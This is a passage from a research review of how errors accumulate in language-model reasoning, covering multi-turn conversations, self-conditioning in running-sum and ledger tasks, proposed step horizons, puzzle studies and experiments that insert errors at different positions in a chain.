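To test whether GPT-4o runs out of facts, one experiment compared 400-word answers on one subject with 400-word answers split equally between two. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% when each subject had its own answer and 88.3% when they shared one. Other pairs showed similar gains, up to 2.9 points. Because total length was the same, length alone can't explain the difference, but having to write in more depth on one subject can. The evidence is indirect, since nobody can count the facts GPT-4o has left, and all of it comes from that one model.

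If models run out of reliable facts as an answer goes on, that would also explain Chakrabarti's finding that the relative decline in accuracy within an answer tends to be larger in bigger models. A very small model is often wrong from the first claim, while a larger one has reliable facts to use up. Chakrabarti points out that accuracy also declines for subjects with a Wikipedia page, but a model can run out of reliable facts about a well-documented person too.

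Running out of remembered facts matters less in a calculation, and error propagation probably matters more, because each step works on earlier results instead of requiring another fact. So although biographies show that accuracy can fall with position without snowballing, they are a poor guide to how often snowballing occurs in mathematics.

### Conversations that stay on the wrong track

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, where a model fills a gap in its instructions with a wrong assumption and keeps working from it. They split 600 complete instructions, for tasks including programming, database queries and arithmetic, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete instructions. When the models received all the pieces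 in one message, they kept 95% of their score on the complete instructions, so the rewording accounted for little of the drop.

Each model attempted each task ten times under each condition. In conversation, its 90th-percentile score fell by 16% and the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, so its bad runs worsened much more than its good ones. Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a complete answer too early and then kept relying on it after the user had supplied information that contradicted it. The performance of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell by about 36% and 39%, no better than the rest.

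In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction across two turns was enough to cause the problem, and splitting it across eight wasn't much worse. This fits an early commitment by the model better than a gradual loss of accuracy as the conversation gets longer.

Laban and colleagues also tried ending the conversation with a message that repeated every piece of the instruction. GPT-4o's average over four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, below the 90.9% it scored when a single opening message contained all the pieces. Because the last message contained everything the model needed in both cases, the 14-point gap measures how much the earlier conversation lowered the score. It doesn't separate the effect of the model's wrong attempts from that of the extra text around them.

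*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the losses in multi-turn conversation to misunderstanding rather than a lack of ability, and reduces them by having a second model rewrite the user's ambiguous messages as explicit instructions. It doesn't explain why conversations fail to recover from a misunderstanding, which is the problem *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) addresses. When a user rejects a proposal, the method in that paper estimates which of the assistant's earlier interpretations ruled out what the user wanted, then removes that interpretation, checks it with the user or leaves it alone. In free-form conversations, it reached the right answer with 46% to 79% fewer extra exchanges than the best alternative. This supports the idea that particular wrong inferences delay recovery, although some of the gain came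 from asking the user.

Queen and Zou found in their retest that newer models have less trouble with instructions spread over several turns, so the 39% is probably too high for current systems.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models often check their own work, and Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* that this can make snowballing worse. They asked questions about internet protocol documents, where they could verify each claim, and compared chains that led to false answers with chains that led to correct ones. On questions without planted errors, the chains that led to false answers contained about 6.7 false claims on average, compared with 0.25 in chains that led to correct ones. They also contained about twice as many explicit reflections (9.3 compared with 4.4). Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection reinforces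 false claims.

Harder questions could produce both more errors and more reflection, so this comparison doesn't show which caused which. Lu and colleagues' editing experiment is more informative. They corrected claims at chosen points in the chain, including where the false reasoning began, and let the model continue. The model accepted about 72% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of the false outcomes were reversed. Lu and colleagues interpret this as the model persisting with the flawed chain. We would also expect this result if the model lacked the knowledge, because it would then make another mistake later. If the first false claim were the main cause of the others, correcting it should have helped more often.

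von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did the reverse and inserted false mathematical statements into correct chains. They used nine open-weight reasoning models and problems that all nine had solved. In most cases the models still reached the right answer in at least five of eight continuations, often after a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". This is strong evidence that one false statement needn't ruin a reasoning model's answer. It doesn't show that the models recover equally well from their own mistakes, since another model wrote the false statements and the problems were within their ability.

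Models' own mistakes may be harder for them to correct than inserted ones. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models rarely withdrew wrong answers, and failed to do so when their internal activations showed signs of representing the answer as correct. Changing those activations changed how often the models withdrew answers. A model's own mistake is less likely than an inserted falsehood to conflict with what the model would otherwise have written.

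Whether reasoning models make more false statements overall is also unsettled. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training that combines worked examples with reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, while either method alone tends to increase it.

### What would show that one error caused another

When a model rejects one of its own claims in a separate session, this shows that it could have avoided the claim, but not that an earlier falsehood caused it. Showing the cause requires comparing copies of a text with and without the falsehood, as Zhao and colleagues did by altering first sentences. A stronger test would alter statements that much of the later reasoning depends on.

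The result also depends on what counts as a new error. In the bakery chain that begins with 36 rolls, the error propagates but step accuracy does not fall. Snowballing requires a further false statement, such as an invented delivery of rolls to justify the 36. A study that marks every number against the correct solution would count both chains as the same failure.

Researchers can also study the mistakes a model makes on its own, without inserting any. They can stop a chain at a fixed point, have the model write the next step many times, and separate the attempts that contain an error from those that don't. All the attempts start from the same text and differ only through the random choice of tokens, so the comparison is close to a randomised experiment. Continuing each attempt several times would show how much the model's own error raises the chance of further errors on that problem and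 at that position in the chain.

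## Controlled tasks in which every step is scored

Position effects are hard to measure in biographies and conversations because the steps differ in difficulty and someone has to judge each one. Several research groups have therefore built artificial tasks that repeat a simple operation. A program can check every answer, and step 300 should be no harder than step 3 if the design works.

### A running sum with a rewritten history

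Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

With one word per turn, turn accuracy is the same as step accuracy, while task accuracy requires every turn so far to be right. Suppose the first three words are worth 12, −5 and 30, and a model gives running totals of 13, 8 and 38. Two of its three turns are correct for turn accuracy, but the run fails on task accuracy from the first turn onwards.

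The models were Qwen3 and Gemma3, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing any reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, far above the error rate on the first turn. Turn accuracy declined as the runs went on.

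As a run gets longer, the model has more text to read, and more of that text consists of its own mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues filled the earlier turns with artificial answers, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When none of the earlier answers are wrong, any loss of accuracy since turn 1 must come from the longer context. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the wrong answers must be responsible, because the length hasn't changed.

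After a flawless history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. The drop was smaller in larger models, and three with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were nearly perfect. But even these three became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in their history rose. The evidence for this effect, called self-conditioning, is causal, unlike the evidence from clusters of unsupported claims in ordinary answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples, with the wrong totals in its history serving as the examples.

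The experiment is less informative about runs with few errors. A model that errs on 1% of turns will have about one mistake in its history by turn 100, and one mistake may have a much smaller effect than dozens.

### What thinking changes

When Sinha and colleagues switched on Qwen3's thinking mode, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce a correct result rather than a plausible continuation of the text. The models may also have worked out each total afresh, so that earlier errors did not affect it. The software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers in the new thinking.

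The wrong answers were in earlier turns, not in the chain the model was currently writing, so the result doesn't show that reasoning models are immune to errors within their own chains. Those errors are the most important case for long reasoning chains, and they stay visible to the model until the chain ends.

Models that were only prompted to reason step by step still got worse as the error rate in their history rose. Asking models to recheck the previous total at each turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed faster. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Removing older turns from the context helped, but this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

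Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without any written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. These are the results for models that think first:

| Model (2025) | Additions in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per addition |
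|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column assumes a constant error rate and no corrections, so the models may have made more mistakes than it shows and fixed some of them. Newer models have since overtaken all four. A list of numbers can also be added in any order, so the task is less sequential than it looks. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. Without reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices. With reasoning, they again did substantially better.

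### A ledger that separates memory from arithmetic

A wrong running total doesn't show whether the model looked up the wrong value, added incorrectly or misread the previous total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) uses a task that scores the parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far, the record's code in capitals, the sum of two integers and a copy of a random token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two computers.

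The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. The rate of mistakes in the code or the sum stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step on the first machine, with no clear trend, although the data can't rule out a doubling. The hazard for errors in recognizing duplicates, however, rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second half. The figures on the second machine were almost the same.

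The steps in the second half were not equally hard, so the apparent drop in reliability may not be due to position alone. Serval placed repeats 5, 40, 150 or 300 records after the original, and the two longer distances occurred only late in the run. The counts below are from the first machine and include errors made after the first error.

| Type of error | First 200 steps | Last 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
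| Missed a repeat from 5 or 40 records back | 7 of 120 (5.8%) | 4 of 100 (4.0%) |
| Missed a repeat from 150 records back | no such repeats | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Missed a repeat from 300 records back | no such repeats | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Reported a new code as a repeat | 1 of 3,860 (0.03%) | 39 of 3,740 (1.0%) |

At the same recall distance, the model did no worse late in the run than early. The rise came from repeats that were further back and from false alarms. False alarms rose from 1 to 39 on one machine and from 1 to 56 on the other, although a late record has, on average, only about three times as many predecessors as an early one. If each old code carried the same small risk of being confused with a new one, false alarms would have risen only about threefold. So the risk per old code must have grown too, perhaps because similar codes interfere with one another or because the context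 was longer. Serval's design can't separate these explanations.

Self-conditioning isn't needed to explain the rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the duplicate hazard on the first machine still went from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, though five errors is a small number. In a separate comparison, the hazard after step 173 was much lower for larger models, at 1.3% for the 8B model, 0.16% for the 14B and about 0.05% for the 32B.

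### How added text broke the counter

The counter was perfect only when nothing came between the records. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose and invented codes before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines, while errors in the codes and sums hardly changed. A useful block, which listed the codes already seen, cut duplicate errors by about three-quarters on one machine but also made the counter fail in every run.

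Another experiment shows why a broken counter rarely recovers. At about step 100, Serval changed one number in the model's history to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, so the error carried forward with no loss of step accuracy. When each later message also stated the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

Serval then tested whether such reminders could protect the counter from the irrelevant text, using 20 runs of 200 steps for each condition.

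| Text added to the irrelevant block | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong counter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 37% |
| Neutral filler as long as the reminder | 19 | 43% |
| One reminder, after the first error | 15 | 21% |
| A reminder before every message | 0 | 0% |

The filler shows that extra length wasn't what helped, although the reminder's wording may have mattered as well as its number. One reminder did not reliably correct the count. Of the 15 runs that received it, five never returned to the right count, and four others returned to it for at least five steps before going wrong again. The test software calculated the true count for the reminders, and a real agent would need a similarly reliable source.

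*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) hypothesizes that a model also reasons less reliably once its context contains a lot of its own earlier work that is irrelevant to the current problem, and supports this with a synthetic experiment. Serval's results suggest that the damage depends on what the model has to carry forward, since the same text that severely disrupted the counter barely affected the sums.

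### A proposed limit of 19 to 31 steps

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that the architecture of language models limits how many exact steps they can take unaided. In their main task, the model has to turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 elements into another by swapping neighbours and write out the list after each swap. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Across the 12 models, the depth at which accuracy fell to 50% ranged from 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini.

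They attribute this to an error rate that rises along the chain as attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text, becomes more spread out:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γ′ × d

For GPT-4o they estimate ε₀ = 2% and γ′ = 0.1 percentage points per step, so the error rate is 2.1% at step 1 and 5% at step 30. The chance of getting through d steps without an error is then roughly

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

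which falls to 50% at about 22 steps.

However, a constant error rate gives the same horizon. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that 3.1% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 8.9% after an incorrect one. If the hazard were 3.1% at every position, the horizon would be ln(0.5)/ln(0.969), or 22 steps. The table compares both versions with GPT-4o's results, using the midpoint of each depth range.

| Depth | GPT-4o's accuracy | Constant 3.1% error rate | Rising error rate |
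|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 87.5% | 84% | 88% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 61% | 65% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 45% | 43% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 33% | 26% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 24% | 14% |
| 51–60 | 6.6% | 17% | 7% |

Up to depth 30, the two fit about equally well. Beyond that, the rising rate fits much better, as expected, because Guo, Wu and Yiu fitted it to these results. But deeper puzzles differ in more than the number of steps. An 8-element list is never more than 28 swaps from its target, so the deepest puzzles had longer lists, which are harder to copy and update. The models could also write at most 8,192 visible tokens, which may have cut off some of the longest answers. Comparing the hazard at different positions within puzzles of the same list length would directly test whether it rises.

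The difference between the error rates after a correct step (3.1%) and after an incorrect one (8.9%) could come from self-conditioning, or from some chains being harder and containing more errors throughout. Even if self-conditioning causes the entire difference, the two-state chain has a long-run error rate of only 3.3%, barely above the rate after a correct step. An influence that reaches only from one step to the next can't produce the steep decline at greater depths.

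### Is the limit architectural?

The main evidence that training can't remove the limit is an experiment in which Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 shortest-possible solutions. Accuracy improved by 6.2 percentage points at depths up to 10, by 1.6 points at depths 21 to 30 and by 0.2 points beyond 40. A modest amount of imitation training therefore barely helped one small model with deep puzzles, but a larger model, more data or reinforcement learning might still succeed.

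The theory doesn't establish a ceiling either. Guo, Wu and Yiu calculate that one attention layer of a GPT-3-sized model could distinguish states containing roughly 18,000 bits, while a 16-element list needs only 44. They accept that total capacity is not the constraint and point instead to attention spreading out over a long chain. But the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the required rise in the error rate. The rest would have to come from a drop in attention to the relevant earlier states, which they didn't measure.

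They also found that the horizon grew with network width in four open-weight models, but a formula based on parameter count fits those four points equally well. The smaller o3-mini got further than o3. They ran both reasoning models at medium effort, so more thinking might have extended both horizons. A general ceiling near 30 exact steps is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 2,176 additions, even though a running total is easier to track than a 16-element list. The range of 19 to 31 is better read as describing those 12 models under those conditions.

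Tools made a much larger difference than training. On puzzles deeper than 20, models with an exact solver got 76% to 94% right, compared with 17% to 42% without it. This is a strong practical reason to use software when a problem has an exact solution, but it doesn't explain much about why late steps fail, because the solver did the whole task and the model only had to call it and report the result. Testing a tool that stored the current list but let the model choose the swaps would show how much of the failure comes from losing track of the list. Even with the solver, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% on the shallowest puzzles to 82% on the deepest, since it could still make mistakes when passing the problem to the solver or reporting the answer.

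### Failure that sets in faster than errors multiply

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, provide better evidence that the hazard depends on length. They gave GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models three repetitive tasks to do without tools: moving every letter in a string one place along the alphabet, adding two N-digit numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics while keeping track of an overall factor. An answer counted only if all of it was correct.

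In all 19 combinations of model and task, the share of perfect answers fell faster with length than a fixed error rate per symbol would predict. It reached 50% at lengths between 7 and 344. Hou and colleagues describe the decline with the formula

P(all correct) = exp(−β₀ × N × αᴺ⁻¹)

where α = 1 means a constant error rate. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.02, accuracy is 88% at length 50, 49% at 100 and 6% at 150. With α = 1 it would still be 86% at 150. Other formulas with two parameters fit about as well, so the steep decline is better established than this particular equation.

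A mixture of easy and hard problems would flatten the curve, so it can't explain the steepness. The steepness also doesn't show that earlier mistakes affect later steps, as Hou and colleagues infer, because such effects can't change the share of answers without any mistake. The error rate per step before any mistake has occurred must be higher in longer tasks. Errors could become more likely towards the end of the string, or a longer string could make them more likely at every position. Comparing error rates at the twentieth letter in short and long strings would distinguish these explanations. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so strings of 100 letters meant a reply of about 1,000 letters.

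Hou and colleagues offer a model from statistical physics in which the correctness of each position influences all the others. The model reproduces the sudden drop, but only because they assume these influences don't weaken as the string gets longer. With the scaling physicists normally use for such models, the drop disappears.

Splitting the work gives more direct evidence. On the quantum task, the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half its answers right rose from about 80 to 136 when it did the work in two parts, and to 155 with three. If every symbol had a fixed error rate, splitting would not have improved accuracy, because the parts' chances of success would multiply to the original figure. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because, even when all its partial answers were right, it combined them incorrectly in 18% of cases with two parts and 24% with three.

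### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

In the best-known study of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles, with a simulator checking each move. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

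On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, and around that point the models' reasoning began to get shorter. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and a checker-jumping puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have a fundamental difficulty with exact computation. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models evidently had a correct plan, because they followed it for many moves, but failed in carrying it out. A failure in execution would also explain why providing the algorithm didn't help.

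*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus according to its acknowledgements, objects that some puzzles were impossible and that some failures reflected limits on output. The first objection is correct for the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross with restrictions on who may be left together. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, but a boat that size can't get six or more pairs across, so a score of zero on those puzzles isn't evidence about the models' ability. The objection doesn't explain the failures with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four.

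The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which is too few to list every move for the tallest towers. At ten tokens per move, a tower of 12 discs needs about 41,000 tokens and one of 13 discs needs more than 80,000. But the models began to fail at eight discs, which take 255 moves and about 2,500 tokens.

The position of the first wrong move is more informative than the final score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs, but with 12 discs it failed before move 50. The shortest solution for 12 discs begins with the complete solution for 10, so the first 1,023 moves are identical. The model was therefore less reliable at the same early positions when the whole puzzle was larger. The shorter reasoning on large puzzles might explain this, and it fits the *Comment*'s suggestion that models respond to their own context limits. Cut-off answers and the accumulation of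 earlier steps don't explain it. The comparison is imperfect because the simulator also accepted longer solutions and there were only 25 attempts at each size.

Shojaee and colleagues also located the complete solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried while thinking. With one to four discs, later attempts tended to be worse than earlier ones. With five to seven, later attempts were slightly better, and with eight or more, almost all attempts were wrong regardless of position. Part of the decline on easy puzzles may come from the method, which counted each unique solution only once. After the model finds the right answer, repeating it doesn't add to the count, but a different attempt does and is likely to be wrong.

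### How far artificial tasks generalise

The error rates in these experiments don't carry over to ordinary work. They range from about one in 10,000 to several percent, depending on the model, the task and whether the model could think first. A working agent can also run a program to keep a count or add up a list, and it can often undo a mistake. But it has to decide what to do next, which the running-sum and ledger tasks don't require. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real tasks.

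A mechanism found by intervention is more likely to generalise than an error rate, but there is still little direct evidence that this one does. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text. These shares are probably too high, because an agent that can't do something will also repeat its mistakes. Replacing the mistakes in an agent's log with correct actions and letting the agent continue would be equivalent to the rewritten-history experiment.

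Guo, Wu and Yiu found horizons of 19 to 30 on tasks from software repair, web navigation and database queries, close to those for their puzzles. They chose these tasks because they require exact tracking of a changing state, so the agreement doesn't extend to work where an approximate answer is enough.

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code that simulates three-dimensional scenes in which one event leads to the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Fable 5.1's score fell by a similar amount when it worked through Claude Code, a program for running it as a coding agent. Without Claude Code, its score dropped sharply at around five stages. GPT-6 Astra also held up better inside a coding agent, so the results depend on the surrounding software as well as the model.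 These scores are for whole sequences, and a constant loss of 13% to 15% per stage would produce a fall to one-fifth, so they don't show whether later stages are less reliable than earlier ones.

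## Experiments that insert an error early or late in the chain

Researchers measure how much harm one error does in ordinary reasoning by taking a chain that leads to the right answer, corrupting one step, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. They repeat this at several positions in the same chain to compare early and late errors on the same problem.

Suppose an experimenter changes step 3 of the bakery chain to 34 + 24 = 68. The model may carry the error into its answer (68 ÷ 2 = 34, so 5 boxes), correct it openly ("wait, 34 + 24 is 58"), or write 58 ÷ 2 = 29 without comment. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, call these outcomes error propagation, self-correction and silent bypass. Propagation is fairly easy to identify because they count any continuation with a wrong final answer. Correction and bypass are much harder to tell apart. When they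 had an AI model sort the continuations that reached the right answer, the share it labelled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89% across four wordings of the instructions.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), an early use of the method, tested whether models use their written reasoning at all. If a mistake never changes the answer, the model may be ignoring the chain. So when an inserted error does little harm, the model may be good at recovering or may not have needed the corrupted step.

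According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), recovery should also depend on the evidence left in the text. A model that has miscopied a number from the question can look it up again, but after a miscalculation it has to redo the work. If the wrong result appears twice, the text contains more evidence for it. This gives no simple rule about position, because early steps often copy numbers that the model can still check, but an early mistake is also followed by more steps that can reuse it.

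### A wrong first step or a wrong last one

Liao, Chen and colleagues argue in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) that the first step matters most. They tested two small reasoning models on 60 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They ended a step wherever the model wrote "Alternatively", so one step could run to more than a thousand tokens. In unedited chains, final accuracy was 40% lower when the first step pointed to a wrong answer, though a hard question could make both the first step and the final answer wrong.

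Their experiment placed a nearly complete solution at the start of the model's thinking. They took a correct final write-up and removed the sentences that announced the answer. In the corrupted version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively".

| Model | Accuracy, correct opening | Accuracy, corrupted opening | Tokens written after corrupted opening |
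|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 8,087 |

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, report the opposite pattern and call it "late-stage fragility". They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, on GSM8K word problems. They inserted errors by either changing a number slightly or replacing an operation with its inverse, such as plus with minus.

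| Error | Steps in chain | Corrupted step | Accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 | 2 | 81.1% | 14.6 |
| Number | 4 | 3 | 66.2% | 29.6 |
| Number | 4 | 4 | 44.1% | 51.7 |
| Operation | 3 | 2 | 78.3% | 17.9 |
| Operation | 3 | 3 | 39.4% | 56.8 |

The paper explains the pattern by saying that the model becomes committed to its line of reasoning, but it doesn't measure commitment. Its appendix also gives different results for number errors, with drops of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points at steps 2, 3 and 4, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. If those figures are right, the position of a number error made almost no difference to the size of the drop.

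Zhang, Wu and colleagues also built ASCoT, a method that checks and repairs risky steps and treats later steps as riskier. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 86.9% on GSM8K, compared with 84.3% when it gave all positions equal weight. This fits their claim, but the two versions may also have differed in how many steps they repaired.

### Both studies corrupted the answer

These results conflict less than they seem to. The last step of a GSM8K solution usually calculates the answer, so an error there makes the answer wrong and leaves no later steps in which to notice it. The corrupted opening that Liao and colleagues used is also a finished solution with a wrong answer, even though it comes at the beginning of the thinking. The largest drop in both experiments therefore came from a model accepting a wrong result at the end of otherwise sound work. Liao and colleagues didn't insert errors at later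 positions, so their experiment can't show that the beginning is especially vulnerable.

The two models may have differed because one reasoned for longer after the error. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote about 1,100 tokens after the corrupted opening and lost 66 points, while Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,100 and lost 34. Qwen3-8B's longer continuations left more room to solve the problem again, though the models also differ in other ways.

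Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, directly tested the influence of a stated answer. The model read a whole chain before answering, so the steps after a corrupted one stayed intact. Garcia corrupted the first, middle or last third of GSM8K solutions that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", then repeated the test without that line. Garcia also used a separate set of 60 artificial problems whose solutions defined the important quantities at the start and never restated the answer at the end.

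| Solutions and model | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with answer line, Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 98% | 97% | 21% |
| GSM8K without answer line, Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| Artificial problems, Phi-3-mini | 80% | 3% | 72% | 70% |

Removing one line reduced the harm from late corruption from 76 points to 4. On the artificial problems, almost all the harm came from corrupting the first third. Either early or late steps could therefore appear to matter most, depending on where the solutions put the important numbers. Early corruption does little harm in the first row partly because the model can still copy the correct answer from the end.

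Larger models copied the stated answer less often. When Garcia put a wrong answer line after correct reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B never gave the right answer, and Mistral-7B gave it 2% of the time. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, gave it 39% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B gave it 94% of the time. The wrong line was worded more forcefully for the two 7B models, so size may not explain the whole difference. But with the normal answer line, corrupting the last third of the chain also lowered accuracy less in a larger model, by 17 points for Qwen2.5-14B compared with 76 for the 3B model.

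### When the number of remaining steps is held fixed

Jia and Mu inserted errors at three positions and, unlike Zhang, Wu and colleagues, included problems much harder than GSM8K. They used 7,691 correct chains from Gemma-2-9B-IT, an ordinary chat model. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Some errors were a changed number or operation, and others were a false argument or a confidently stated wrong answer.

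The table shows how often the final answer was wrong.

| Steps left after the error | Error 25% of the way through | Error at 50% | Error at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 33.5% | 27.4% | 22.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 29.4% | 23.1% | 30.6% |

Across all chains, early errors propagated most. Among cases with three or four steps left, late errors propagated slightly more than early ones, and errors in the middle propagated least. Jia and Mu describe this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within groups.

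Jia and Mu looked at the number of remaining steps because an early error leaves more of them. Errors propagated in 19.7% of cases with one or two steps left and in 41.0% with nine or more. But holding the number of remaining steps fixed means comparing chains of different lengths. If three or four steps remain after the 25% mark, the whole chain has about four or five steps. If three or four remain after the 75% mark, it has about 12 to 16. Jia and Mu attribute the late result to short chains, but it comes from long ones. The second row therefore compares short chains with long ones, and the two tend to come from different kinds of problem.

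How often an error propagates depends heavily on the kind of problem. Among late errors with three or four steps left, 38.1% propagated on BIG-Bench Hard, 25.9% on MMLU and 4.8% on GSM8K. A different mix of problems can therefore change the overall rate even if the position is the same.

The first row is the fairer test of position. Jia and Mu applied every kind of corruption at all three positions, and the three groups are about the same size, so they should contain a similar mix of problems. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the fall from 33.5% to 22.5%. It is still unclear whether the position itself matters, because an early error also comes after fewer correct steps, which could make it harder to notice.

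Some failures attributed to early errors may also have other causes. After an early corruption, the model must rewrite most of the solution, and on a hard problem it may make an unrelated mistake. Jia and Mu could estimate how often this happens by rewording a step without changing its meaning, deleting the rest of the chain in the same way, and counting how many continuations still fail.

### Difficulty matters more than position

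The gap between early and late errors is 11 points, but differences between tasks are much larger. Changes to numbers or operations propagated in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5% on the multi-step arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard. Across 29 MMLU subjects, all with the same question format and kinds of corruption, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

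A likely reason is that a model can re-solve an easy problem from the question, whatever the chain contains, but on a hard problem it has to rely on the intermediate results, including the wrong one. This also helps explain why the position of an error can have opposite effects in different datasets.

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to task difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of corruption. The model didn't include position, so these figures can't be used to compare the effects of difficulty and position. The kind of corruption can still matter a great deal on a particular task. On the multi-step arithmetic problems, false verbal statements propagated in 18.6% of cases, less than a third of the rate for changed numbers.

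Human reviewers also found that the automatic labels overstated propagation on BIG-Bench Hard. In a small random sample, they judged 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard answers wrong, compared with 44% under the original labels. The rate was still higher than on MMLU (15%) or GSM8K (0%), so the order of the three datasets is unchanged, but the gaps between them are probably smaller than in the main figures.

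### Timing and cost in reasoning models

von Recum and colleagues, whose nine reasoning models usually recovered from inserted falsehoods, also varied the timing. They intervened 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through each chain. Besides adding false facts and wrong steps, they inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the opening of an unrelated chain, and in other cases had a second model add a correct step or paraphrase the chain so far. They used 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems.

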